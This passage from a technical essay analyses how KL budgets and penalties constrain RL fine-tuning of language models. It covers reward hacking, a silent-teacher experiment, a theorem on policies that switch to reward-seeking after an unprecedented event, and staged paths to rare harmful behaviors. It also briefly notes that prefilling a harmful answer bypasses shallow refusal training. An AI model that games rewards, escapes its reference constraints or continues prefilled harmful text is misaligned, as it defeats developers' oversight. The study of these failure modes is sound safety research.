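The results about heavy tails require no assumption about how errors relate to true utility. Kwa and colleagues also have a more reassuring theorem, which assumes that the two are independent. If both are also light-tailed and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's expected utility grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens.

Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate the independence assumption. Otherwise, it would be hard to explain why Gao and colleagues found that true scores fell under heavy optimization, even though reward models appear light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues suggest that responses with large errors also tend to have features that people dislike.

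Selecting for reward can also fail when the errors average zero at every level of utility. Suppose mediocre responses have noisy rewards and all others have accurate ones. Almost all of the highest rewards will then go to mediocre responses with large errors, so selecting for reward will not find the excellent ones.

The heavy-tail theorems show that certain policies exist, but not that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues expect that under a fixed KL penalty, reward and KL would more likely both grow without limit, which could still allow true utility to grow. They are more worried about a hard budget. Once a policy gets most of its reward from rare, extreme errors, enlarging those errors can raise reward more than improving its ordinary responses. If both changes use up KL, the optimizer gets the most reward by giving up quality and using the budget for the errors.

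## How a KL budget is spent over a long sequence of tokens

The KL of a whole response is the sum of the KL contributions from its tokens. A policy can therefore spread 20 nats over thousands of tokens, or use nearly all 20 on the first few tokens and then follow the reference for the rest.

### Adding up the tokens

Because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, the log of its density ratio is a sum with one term per token:

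log( π(y) / π0(y) ) = Σ log( π(yₜ | xₜ) / π0(yₜ | xₜ) ),

where yₜ is token t and xₜ is all the text before it, including the prompt. Now average both sides over responses drawn from the trained policy. For any given xₜ, the average of the term for token t is the KL between the two models' distributions over the next token. This gives the chain rule for tokens:

KL(π‖π0) = average over responses from π of Σ KL( π(· | xₜ) ‖ π0(· | xₜ) ).

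The marker that ends a response counts as a token, so the rule holds for responses of any length.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) uses this rule to measure KL more accurately. The usual estimate from sampled responses can be negative, even though the true KL can't. Amini and colleagues instead compute the exact KL over the whole vocabulary at each position of a sampled response. Both estimates are correct on average, but theirs is never negative and never has higher variance.

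The chain rule averages the per-token KL over text that the trained policy writes. So if training makes a model begin its replies in an unusual way, the KL at later tokens depends on how the reference would continue that beginning, rather than one of its own ordinary ones.

### Small averages per token

Making a one-in-a-billion behavior certain takes 20.7 nats, which averages 0.021 nats per token over a 1,000-token response and 0.0002 nats per token over 100,000 tokens.

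Such amounts would hardly be noticeable if they were spread evenly. If the reference gives two tokens a 50% chance each, 0.02 nats can shift the split to 60–40, and 0.0002 nats can shift it to 51–49. But a policy that uses all 20.7 nats on a handful of tokens and copies the reference everywhere else has the same average per token, even though its behavior may have changed completely.

A per-token limit also becomes looser as the text gets longer. At 0.02 nats per token, the total is 20 nats for a 1,000-token answer but 2,000 nats for an agent that writes 100,000 tokens in an episode. A budget of 2,000 nats is enough to make an event with a reference probability of 10⁻⁸⁶⁸ certain. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about the total KL rather than the KL per token.

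### Paying once for a lasting change

Among policies that always produce an event A, the one with the lowest KL divergence from the reference is the reference conditioned on A. Let hₜ be the probability, under the reference, that the response will end up in A given its first t tokens. The conditioned policy multiplies the reference's probability of each next token by hₜ/hₜ₋₁, the factor by which that token changes the chance of A. The logs of these ratios add up to log(1/p) over the whole response, because h starts at p, the reference's probability of A, and ends at 1. The policy therefore uses its KL budget on the tokens that make A more likely, and uses almost none of it once A is nearly certain.

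Suppose 2 percent of the online shop's reference replies open with an apology, half of those then promise a refund, and no other replies promise one. Always promising a refund takes 4.6 nats. The apology raises the chance of a refund promise from 1 percent to 50 percent, so 3.9 of the 4.6 nats come from the opening. The other 0.7 come from the words that lead from the apology to the promise.

A policy could also change only the opening. If it always apologized and then followed the reference for every later token, it would promise a refund half the time, at a KL divergence of 3.9 nats. The minimum KL divergence for a 50 percent refund rate is only 1.6 nats, but always apologizing requires no training on anything after the first few words.

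Repeated behaviors can be especially cheap. Imagine a reference model that writes conversations between a teacher and a student. In one conversation in a thousand, the teacher never says anything. In the others, the teacher stays silent on 1 percent of turns, independently of what came before. A policy that is always silent then pays as follows:

| Turn | Reference's probability of silence, given silence so far | KL for this turn |
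|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 4.51 nats |
| 2 | 10% | 2.30 nats |
| 3 | 91% | 0.09 nats |
| 4 | 99.9% | 0.001 nats |

After two silent turns, the reference model assigns the highest probability to this being one of the conversations with a silent teacher, so it predicts more silence. The total KL never exceeds log(1,000), or 6.9 nats, however long the conversation lasts. If the reference had no such conversations and instead produced silence independently on 1 percent of turns, each silent turn would add 4.6 nats, and a hundred would add 460.

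The switch therefore uses little of the KL budget when the reference model gives the behavior a high probability of continuing once it has begun. If the reference model repeatedly gives a high probability to stopping, keeping the behavior going uses more of the budget each time.

### An experiment with a silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues observed this kind of switch in a real language model, in a paper at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. Their reference was the base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open model trained only to predict text. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens. They meant the reward to be plausible but imperfect,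 since a good teacher often has happy students but shouldn't do just anything to please them.

The researchers left Mixtral unchanged and trained a single layer that read its internal activations and adjusted its next-token probabilities. An extra output of this layer set the fraction of the remaining KL budget to use on the next token. The budget rose from zero to its final value over the first 3 million of 6 million training steps. The researchers ran three experiments with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat experiments because its agent got much less reward than the others.

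The agents learned to say nothing. When the teacher is silent, the student tends to be silent too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Empty turns use few tokens, so many more of them fit into an episode. The 20-nat policy also changed from double to single line spacing, which fit in still more turns. The 10-nat policy's budget was too small to change the spacing or ensure that every turn was empty, but it used almost all of that budget to move toward silence and had moderate success.

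Most of the KL came from the first few empty replies. After that, staying silent added very little KL, because the transcript was full of empty turns and Mixtral predicted more of them. The policy's design may have contributed to the early use of the budget. At the start of training, the extra output was set to use 1/16 of the remaining budget on each token, and a policy that kept this setting would use 64 percent of its budget in its first 16 tokens. Training could change the setting, though, and the setting doesn't explain why continued silence added so little KL.

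Cohen and colleagues then trained the agents for another 3 million steps on episodes of 512 tokens, with the same total budgets. This halved the average KL per token, but more of each conversation now came after the switch. The share of the teacher's turns that were empty stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20.

To judge quality, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often the first policy in each pair won.

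| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20-nat policy against Mixtral | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10-nat policy against Mixtral | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20-nat policy against 10-nat policy | 17.7% | 14.3% |

The teacher became worse and simpler as the budget increased. The 95 percent margins of error range from 2.2 to 5.1 percentage points, so the ranking is clear.

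Cohen and colleagues also ask how far these policies are from the people whose text Mixtral imitates. In one transcript, the student says "I didn't want to bother you" and the teacher repeatedly gives no answer. The researchers doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 would go like this, and since e¹⁰ is about 22,000, they infer that the 10-nat policy is more than 10 nats away from real conversations. The calculation is exact only if the policy always behaves this way. If it did so in 80 percent of conversations, the inference would require such behavior to occur in fewer than one real conversation in 500,000. It is still quite believable that a teacher who never speaks would be that rare.

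The experiment covers one task and one language model, which was nearly state of the art at the time but is now far behind. The judge was also automated, although human judges seem very unlikely to prefer the silent teacher. More importantly, silence is a mild fault that the reference already produces fairly readily. A budget of 10 or 20 nats was enough for a lasting change in style, but the researchers didn't try to produce a one-in-a-billion behavior.

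### Why simple behaviors stay cheap

The same paper has a theorem about why a policy can stay within a small KL budget of an imitator and still act as a silent teacher, or do something much worse. The imitator in the theorem is ideal and considers every computer program that could predict what the humans will do next. Each program starts with a weight of 2 to the minus its length in bits, so shorter programs count for more, and the imitator updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes the humans. This is a version of Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that no real computer can carry out.

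Suppose an event E has never happened before. We can add an instruction to any program the imitator considers so that, once E happens, the program stops imitating humans, searches for a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward, and follows that policy. The instruction takes Δ bits, which must describe E, the reward and the target amount of reward, and include some fixed code for the search.

The original program and the modified one make identical predictions until E happens. No amount of earlier data can tell them apart, so the modified program keeps at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. This is true for every program, so together the modified programs hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E occurs. The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The density ratio can't exceed 2^Δ,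 and the KL is at most Δ · log 2, or 0.69 nats per bit. (The theorem as printed divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a weaker bound.)

The term log(1/p) stays small for behaviors with short descriptions, even if the humans would never behave that way. The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent acts after E. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

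An agent can also wait for such an event before it switches away from the reference. By the chain rule, it uses no KL while it copies the reference, so its whole budget is still available when the event happens.

But the theorem doesn't show that a budget of 20 nats is dangerous. Twenty nats correspond to a Δ of 29 bits, which is less than four characters of ordinary program text. If the added code took 100 characters, the bound would be 555 nats. Cohen and colleagues describe this fixed code as small, but it includes a search over possible futures and Bayes' rule, so it would be surprising if it fit into 29 bits in any natural programming language. The theorem is more worrying for long-lived agents, whose budgets might grow with their lifetimes while the KL needed for a switch stays fixed.

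The experiment supports some steps of this argument. Mixtral left enough probability on a simple, unhelpful behavior for reinforcement learning to find and amplify it. The researchers acknowledge that they did not verify the step that policies with nearly maximal reward have short descriptions because they are nearly optimal. Silence was simple for reasons unrelated to being nearly optimal. The agents also shifted to silence from the start of the conversation, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would wait for something unprecedented before changing its behavior.

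Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible model of the humans gives it. These probabilities can add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a human for help. If the correct model of the humans is among the plausible ones, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the humans do. Any policy within a given KL of this imitator is then within the same KL of the humans, so it can't take any action that they would never take.

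The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows how to build a practical version. Even with a perfect one, a KL budget of log(1/p) would still be enough to make a behavior with probability p near-certain.

### Where trained models use their KL

Other researchers have since measured how the difference between a trained model and its reference varies over a response, and safety training often appears to concentrate that difference at the start. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) describes models whose training mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply to a harmful request, so that the reply begins with a refusal. At later tokens, these models are close to the base model, which completes the refusal simply because it tends to continue text consistently. If someone supplies the beginning of a harmful answer that extends past the tokens that training changed, the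 same tendency makes the model likely to continue it.

The paper also offers an explanation for this pattern. The base model already predicts the later tokens of a refusal well once it has seen the beginning, so they contribute little to the training gradient. *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space* (2025) likewise states that safety-trained models often use most of their KL budget on the first few tokens. Its method adjusts responses while the model is running and spreads the KL evenly over all positions.

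Safety training often concentrates KL early in the response, but it can also keep KL high throughout. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports on a reasoning model trained to think through the safety of a request. The model's KL from its base stays high throughout the response on safety prompts and is low on general prompts.

Reinforcement learning on math problems produces changes that are sparse but less concentrated at the start. In *Sparse but Critical*, Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is related to KL but can't exceed log 2, so the results show where the models differ but not how many nats each difference adds to the KL. In one version, more than 83 percent of token positions had a divergence near zero, even though its training had no KL penalty. In the other, more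 than 98 percent did. The average divergence was highest near the beginning of responses and rose slightly at the end, but individual responses had large differences scattered throughout.

In the team's comparison, supervised training on example answers changed many more positions. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) also found that KL was consistently lower after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, and that the changes were mostly at words such as "But" and "So".

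Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested how much a few tokens can do by inserting a trained model's choices into text written by its base model, a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. On 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 10.0 percent on a typical attempt and the trained model solved 19.3 percent. The trained model usually began with the word "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with this word, and changing nothing else, raised its score to 13.2 percent, an increase equal to 35 percent of the gain from training.

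The rest of the gain required changes later in the response. When the researchers used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' preferences differed, which was about 4 percent of all tokens, the score rose to 18.4 percent. The base model still generated the other 96 percent, but its responses became nearly twice as long, close to the trained model's usual length. Simple rules that inserted words such as "Wait" at fixed kinds of places made the results worse, so adding a few typical words was not enough to reproduce the full skill.

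This suggests a limit to the one-time switch. Once silence or refusal has begun, it can continue on its own, because the base model only has to repeat a pattern. But solving a hard problem takes good choices at many points, so a policy that used its whole KL budget on the opening would miss most of the improvement. A harmful behavior that requires skill the reference model lacks might need a large KL budget for the same reason, though these studies don't test that.

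Zhang, Lu and colleagues also tried to predict which 10% of positions would have the highest KL. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the base model's uncertainty about the next token scored about 0.95, while position in the response scored only 0.55 to 0.57. A developer who checks the KL of only the opening tokens could therefore miss many of the places where training has changed the model.

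## When reward outweighs a KL penalty, and whether training finds the behavior

Under a KL penalty, how much KL a policy uses depends on how much reward it gains by using it. The penalty subtracts β from the reward for each nat of KL. If a one-in-a-billion behavior gets 20.7β more reward than anything else the model does, the optimal policy shows it in half of all responses. Many recent training recipes set β so low that a reward lead of a few hundredths of a point is enough. Training may still never reach that policy, because it mostly reinforces what the model already produces.

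### The optimal policy

For a reward r, define a new policy by

π*(y) = π0(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z,

where Z = Σ π0(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any policy π, the log of π(y)/π*(y) equals log( π(y)/π0(y) ) − r(y)/β + log Z. Averaging over responses from π, multiplying by β and rearranging gives

expected reward − β · KL(π‖π0) = β · log Z − β · KL(π‖π*).

The left side is the penalized objective. On the right, only KL(π‖π*) depends on π. This term is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimal policy. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves the result this way.

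Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to statistical physics and to control theory papers from 2005 and 2007, whose results language model researchers largely rediscovered. *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (Pan, Hong and colleagues, 2026) shows that the formula also gives the policy with the lowest KL among those that reach a required average reward.

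Now suppose every output in A earns Δ more than every output outside it. Tilting multiplies the odds of A by exp(Δ/β):

q/(1−q) = p/(1−p) · exp(Δ/β).

For p = 10⁻⁹, the behavior needs the following lead in reward:

| Probability under the optimal policy | Lead Δ | Lead if β = 0.05 | Lead if β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.1β | 0.81 | 0.016 |
| 50% | 20.7β | 1.04 | 0.021 |
| 99% | 25.3β | 1.27 | 0.025 |

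If rewards vary within A and outside it, the factor exp(Δ/β) is replaced by the average of exp(r/β) over A divided by its average outside A, both taken under the reference. When β is small, the highest rewards dominate these averages. A behavior can therefore become near-certain because a few of its instances score very well, even if most score badly.

### An abrupt switch

Raising the behavior's probability from 1 percent to 99 percent takes an additional reward advantage of 9.2β, where β is the KL penalty coefficient, however rare the behavior was at first. With β = 0.001, that is less than a hundredth of a point of reward.

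The switch is just as abrupt if the lead stays fixed and the developer changes β. Suppose the behavior earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy shows a one-in-a-billion behavior in 0.002 percent of responses, so a developer who tested only this setting would have little warning of what happens at lower ones. Lowering β to 0.062 raises the rate to 1 percent, and lowering it to 0.0395 raises it to 99 percent.

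The switch point also depends only weakly on how rare the behavior is. Dymetman calculates that β = 0.23 raises a success rate of 10 percent to 90 percent when the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a behavior 100 million times rarer, the same formula gives β = 0.044 to reach 90 percent, which is about a fifth as large.

*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) proves a similar result for reasoning strategies, defined as groups of solution attempts that training strengthens or weakens together. The optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best strategy if that strategy's lead over the second best, divided by β, exceeds a finite threshold. If the best strategy has reference probability p, then by the odds formula a threshold of log(1/p) + log(1/ε) is enough to keep the combined probability of all the others at or below ε.

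A strong penalty delays this switch for desirable behaviors too. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) applies the formula to pairs of responses. If the reference favors the response that people consider worse by more than Δ/β in log-odds, the optimal policy still favors that response. So a developer who raises β to keep a harmful behavior rare also preserves more of the reference's faults.

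### What a penalty guarantees when rewards are bounded

Suppose the highest and lowest possible rewards differ by R. The reference policy has a KL of zero, so it has no penalty. The optimal policy does at least as well under the penalized objective, so its penalty, β · KL, is at most its gain in reward over the reference, which is at most R. This gives KL ≤ R/β. For R = 1, the limit is 20 nats with β = 0.05 and 1,000 nats with β = 0.001.

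The optimal policy's density ratio is also limited to at most exp(R/β) for any response, so q is at most p · exp(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, this keeps a one-in-a-billion behavior below one response in 45,000. Keeping it below one in 1,000 takes a β of at least 0.072. With β = 0.001, the limit on the ratio is e¹⁰⁰⁰, which is too large to constrain any behavior of interest.

A hard budget gives no such protection. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy's KL is at most 10 nats and the behavior's probability stays at 0.002 percent or below, whereas a hard budget of 10 nats allows 52 percent. The penalty makes extra KL worthwhile only if it raises reward by more than β per nat, while an optimizer under a hard budget can use all 10 nats for a tiny gain in reward if no other use of them would gain more.

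A developer loses this advantage by adjusting β to hit a target KL, as Ziegler and colleagues did. If a one-in-a-billion behavior were the only source of extra reward, the optimal policy at their target of 8 nats would show it in about 42 percent of responses. The guarantee also fails if rewards have no upper limit, as in the heavy-tailed cases. It applies only to the optimal policy, and training might produce a different one.

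### Penalties in published recipes

Most of the following recipes use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *RECIPE* (2026), on planning procedures from instructional videos, uses a relatively strong penalty of β = 0.04. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports β = 0.001 for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) uses the same value. *Through the Valley* (2025), which rewards correct answers with 1 and incorrect ones with 0, sets β to 0.0001. *DeepTool* (2026), on reasoning with tools, sets β to zero, as do all three recipes listed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026).

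Outside GRPO, Pan and colleagues use β = 0.01 when training on a dataset of preferences between responses. If we treat each β as the price of one nat over a whole response, the optimal policies have these properties:

| β | Lead that brings a one-in-a-billion behavior to 50% | Largest KL if rewards run from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.83 | 25 nats |
| 0.01 | 0.21 | 100 nats |
| 0.001 | 0.021 | 1,000 nats |
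| 0.0001 | 0.0021 | 10,000 nats |
| 0 | Any lead | No limit |

The KL limits are loose when the penalty is weak. With a pass-or-fail reward, the optimal policy's KL also can't exceed log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's chance of passing. As β falls toward zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on passing, and its KL approaches log(1/p).

For rewards learned from human comparisons, we can translate the lead into a preference rate. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of preferences that Yang and colleagues also use, the difference between two rewards is the log odds that people prefer the first response. With β = 0.01, a one-in-a-billion behavior reaches 50 percent probability if people prefer it to the alternatives 55 percent of the time. With β = 0.1, they must prefer it 89 percent of the time.

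As Lambert explains, developers usually calculate the KL for each token. Older methods subtract the penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the training loss. The loss in *DeepTool* sums the reward and KL terms over tokens and divides both by the same total number of tokens. This division doesn't change their relative weight, so each nat of KL over the whole response still cancels roughly β of reward.

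GRPO also usually divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which weakens the penalty further. If one response out of 16 succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.24, so a reward difference of 1 counts as 4.1. A nominal β of 0.001 then acts more like 0.00024.

These hyperparameter lists give β but not the total KL that training reached, so they don't directly show which rare behaviors the final policy had enough KL to make near-certain. In 2022, Gao and colleagues plotted their results against the KL of whole responses, which one can compare directly with log(1/p).

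DeepSeek's recipe also replaces the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps. If training reached the optimum before each replacement, each round would multiply the odds of a behavior by exp(Δ/β). Two rounds would have the same effect as one round with β half as large. With β = 0.1 and a lead of 1, a one-in-a-billion behavior would reach 0.002 percent in the first round, 33 percent in the second and 99.99 percent in the third. Someone who measured KL only from the current reference would miss most of the change.

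Experiments suggest that weak KL penalties slow undesirable changes more than they prevent them. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) compares KL coefficients of β = 0 and β = 0.005 in training that rewards models for measures of their own certainty. Models trained this way tend to collapse toward short, uniform responses, and the penalty slowed the collapse only moderately. Huang and colleagues found that GRPO training eventually led to an abrupt drop in accuracy, with or without a KL penalty.

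### The problem of finding a rare behavior

The main objection to treating optimal policies as predictions is that training has to find a behavior before it can reinforce it. Training would have to sample about 3 billion responses to have a 95 percent chance of producing a one-in-a-billion behavior at least once. DeepSeek's recipe samples 512 responses per step, so this would take nearly 6 million steps.

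A single sighting would hardly be enough. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, study an idealized learner that adjusts a separate score for each outcome and follows the exact gradient of expected reward. They prove that the log of the ratio between two outcomes' probabilities changes at the rate

pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ,

where p is an outcome's current probability and a is its reward minus the current average. Each outcome's probability thus multiplies its own learning signal.

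If we treat A and everything else as two outcomes, the log-odds of A grow at a rate of 2q(1−q)Δ. This rate starts out a million times lower for a one-in-a-billion behavior than for a one-in-a-thousand behavior, although making the rarer behavior certain takes only three times as much KL. In this model, the time a rare behavior needs to become common is roughly proportional to 1/p, even without sampling noise.

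Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each outcome's reward by its probability, which removes this slowdown. In practice they estimate the probability from how often the outcome appears in a group of samples. An outcome that never appears still gets no reward, so their method doesn't solve the problem of getting it to appear the first time.

### An experiment that varied the rarity of a behavior

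Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested the objection with small language models that they trained from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In a typical game, the player must open a chest with a key or a hammer. Normally the key works 80 percent of the time and the hammer never works, but occasionally the lock has changed and only the hammer works. If the lock has changed 5 percent of the time, then after two failures with the key, a changed lock is slightly more likely than not, and the hammer becomes the better choice.

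The researchers varied how often this switch after two failures appeared in the training games, from one decision in 23 to one in 23,000. They trained the models by reinforcement learning for 200 steps of 512 attempts, without a KL penalty. Nine of 10 runs with small groups learned the switch when it appeared in one decision in 23, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in one in 232 or less often.

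In these 90 models, training even cut the hammer's small initial probability by between a quarter and a half. The switch was optimal and nothing prohibited it, but the key succeeded far more often, so training mostly reinforced the key.

A group of attempts can teach the switch only if at least one attempt in it uses the hammer and wins. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues calculated the expected number of such groups before training, which predicted success well. The chance of learning the switch was 10% with about 10 expected groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with about 80. This explains why runs with a few large groups did worse than runs with many small groups, even with the same total number of attempts. Only 1 of 10 runs succeeded with groups of 256 attempts, compared with 9 of 10 for groups of 4 or 16.

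More training also made rarer behaviors learnable. With four to eight times the original amount of training, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that had appeared in one decision in 232, almost exactly as the count predicted. The researchers estimate that a 50% chance of learning a switch ten times rarer would require about 40 times the original amount.

If the same threshold held for a behavior that succeeds in one attempt in a billion, a developer would need 35 billion attempts in small groups, about 340,000 times as many as in one of these runs. This figure is rough, because the largest model in the experiments had only 85 million parameters and the threshold changed with model size, learning rate and other settings. Still, direct discovery would look practical only if the figure were too high by several orders of magnitude.

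### Getting there in stages

The objection is much weaker if the behavior can develop through steps that each earn some reward. Suppose one in a thousand of the online shop's reference replies offers the customer a gift voucher. One in a thousand of those offers is for more than the order was worth, and one in a thousand of these promises a new voucher every month for life. The reference makes this lifetime promise once in a billion replies, but customers like each step better than the one before.

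The first 3,000 or so samples have a 95 percent chance of including a voucher offer. Once nearly all replies offer a voucher, another 3,000 or so will probably include one worth more than the order. After training has made those common, 3,000 more will probably include the promise of monthly vouchers. Together these searches take about 9,000 samples instead of 3 billion.

The model must produce each step more than once before training makes that step common. If each step needed 35 successes, as in the puzzle experiment, the three steps would take about 105,000 samples, close to the 102,400 attempts in a single run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues.

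The total KL is the same either way. Each step multiplies the density ratio by 1,000 and uses log(1,000), or 6.9 nats, so by the chain rule the three steps use 20.7 nats. A budget of 21 nats would therefore allow this path. With a KL penalty, each step becomes more likely than not if its reward is at least 6.9β higher than the reward for stopping at the previous step. When β = 0.001, that is a difference of only 0.007.

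Some behaviors have no such path. If a model is rewarded only for guessing a complete password, a partly correct guess gets no reward, so training doesn't reinforce it. A path also fails if one of its steps lowers the reward, because training will then suppress that step. So the sampling objection applies mainly to behaviors that are rewarded only when complete, and to rely on it, developers would have to know in advance which behaviors those are.

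Training can also make a behavior likely without ever trying it, by generalizing from related behaviors. In the puzzle experiment, runs usually learned to switch tools for all nine tested rules or for none. In one run, training never tried the alternative tool for a particular rule, yet the probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. The model had learned a general habit from successes on other rules. A harmful behavior could become more likely in the same way if training rewarded a related, more common behavior.

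### Evidence from larger language models

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) trained two base models on math problems with reinforcement learning for 300 steps. Before and after training, they measured how often each model began its answers with a rewarded opening, one that leads to careful reasoning. For Olmo-3-7B, this opening was a period, two line breaks and "Okay", and its probability rose from 14 to 65 percent. For Qwen3-14B, it was "Alright" followed by a comma, and its probability rose from 4 to 58 percent. The two-bin formula gives minimum KLs of only 0.7 and 1.2 nats for these changes.

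The openings account for much of what the models gained. Forcing Olmo to use its opening raised its accuracy on 500 math problems from 42 to 78 percent without any training. The publicly released version of Olmo trained by reinforcement learning scored 75 percent. Training here made an already fairly common behavior more frequent, as one would expect from the sampling objection.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a model can retain a skill it almost never uses spontaneously. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a late stage of Olmo's training data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. The probability of "Okay" after the usual punctuation fell from 15 percent to about 5 in 10 million. But when the researchers supplied "Okay", the model still reasoned and solved 38.3 percent of the problems, about as many as it solved after "Chicken".

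Making that opening certain again would take 14.5 nats at that position, well within a 20-nat budget. Finding it by chance would take about 6 million samples. Training would do little to favor that opening, though, because "Chicken" now leads to the same skill and is easier to find.

Other studies suggest that reinforcement learning can make a model's rare successes even rarer. Dymetman cites evidence from Yue and colleagues (2025) and others that trained models are right more often on a single attempt but are sometimes less likely than the base model to find at least one correct answer in many attempts. A problem that the base model solves once in several hundred attempts adds almost nothing to its single-attempt score, but the model will probably solve it at least once in a thousand attempts.

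Dymetman's explanation is that many policies earn the maximum pass-or-fail reward, and those that repeat a few correct answers are easier to learn than those that preserve the reference's variety. He illustrates this with three-token sequences that are correct when the first and last tokens match. His policy chose each token based only on the one before it, so it couldn't represent the ideal solution. With β = 0.1, it put 97 percent of its probability on one of the nine correct sequences. A real policy may therefore use considerably more KL than its learned behavior requires.

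This evidence makes it unlikely that ordinary training would find a one-in-a-billion behavior in a single jump. We can infer much less from it about the staged path, because these studies mostly reward only final answers.

### Measuring how rare a behavior is

To use these formulas, a developer needs an estimate of p. Sampling can't provide one if the behavior is too rare to appear in the samples. Jones and colleagues therefore often calculated the probability of a specific harmful output directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes a single pass through the model. Doing this with the reference policy gives a lower limit on p, because other wordings also count as the behavior, and so an upper limit on the KL needed to make the behavior certain.

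Their forecasts of the highest probability among a large set of queries were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, across all settings. They understated the true value in 34 percent of cases. An error of that size matters a lot when predicting how often a behavior will occur, but it changes log(1/p) by only 3.9 nats. So even a crude estimate of p can show whether a behavior is roughly within a budget.

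Developers rarely publish how often a particular habit occurred before and after training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is a partial exception. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and "gremlin" rose by 52 percent. The company traced the habit mainly to a reward for a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company checked, this reward scored answers with these words higher than other answers to the same problem.

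The post gives relative changes and no absolute rates, so we can't calculate the KL, but it was probably tiny. If "goblin" had appeared in one response in 10,000 before the change, a rise of 175 percent would have required a KL of about 0.0001 nats.

The habit also spread beyond the setting where OpenAI had rewarded it. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins, so the word was about 78 times as frequent there as elsewhere. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions.

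Some of the models' outputs then became supervised training data for later models. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the data for GPT-5.5, which used these words more than its predecessor even though it never had the Nerdy personality. When supervised training on such data adds a habit to the reference model, the next round of training starts from a higher p, and a KL limit measured from that reference doesn't count the earlier increase.

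## Density-ratio caps: quantilization and best-of-n sampling

A KL budget limits only the average log density ratio, so it can let a one-in-a-billion behavior become common. A density-ratio cap instead limits the largest ratio. If no response may become more than 16 times as likely as it was under the reference, a one-in-a-billion behavior has a probability of at most 16 in a billion, regardless of the reward or the optimizer. A developer can meet this limit without training by drawing 16 responses from the reference and keeping the best one.

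### What a cap guarantees

Suppose π(y) ≤ C · π0(y) for every response y. Adding this up over the responses in any event A gives

π(A) = Σ π(y) ≤ C · Σ π0(y) = C · p.

The proof assumes nothing about A, so the bound holds even for events that nobody has thought of or built a detector for. Conversely, a policy that raises no event's probability more than C-fold must obey the cap, because a single response is itself an event.

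To compare a cap with a KL budget of B nats, set C = exp(B), so that both limits equal B when we express them in nats. A one-in-a-billion event can then reach these probabilities:

| Limit in nats | Cap C | Highest probability under the KL budget | Highest probability under the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.9% | 2.7 in a billion |
| 5 | 148 | 27% | 1.5 in 10 million |
| 10 | 22,000 | 52% | 2.2 in 100,000 |
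| 15 | 3.3 million | 75% | 0.33% |
| 20 | 485 million | 97% | 49% |

At 10 nats, the highest probability the cap allows for the event is more than 20,000 times lower than the highest the KL budget allows. At 20 nats it is lower only by a factor of two, and at 20.7 nats both limits allow certainty.

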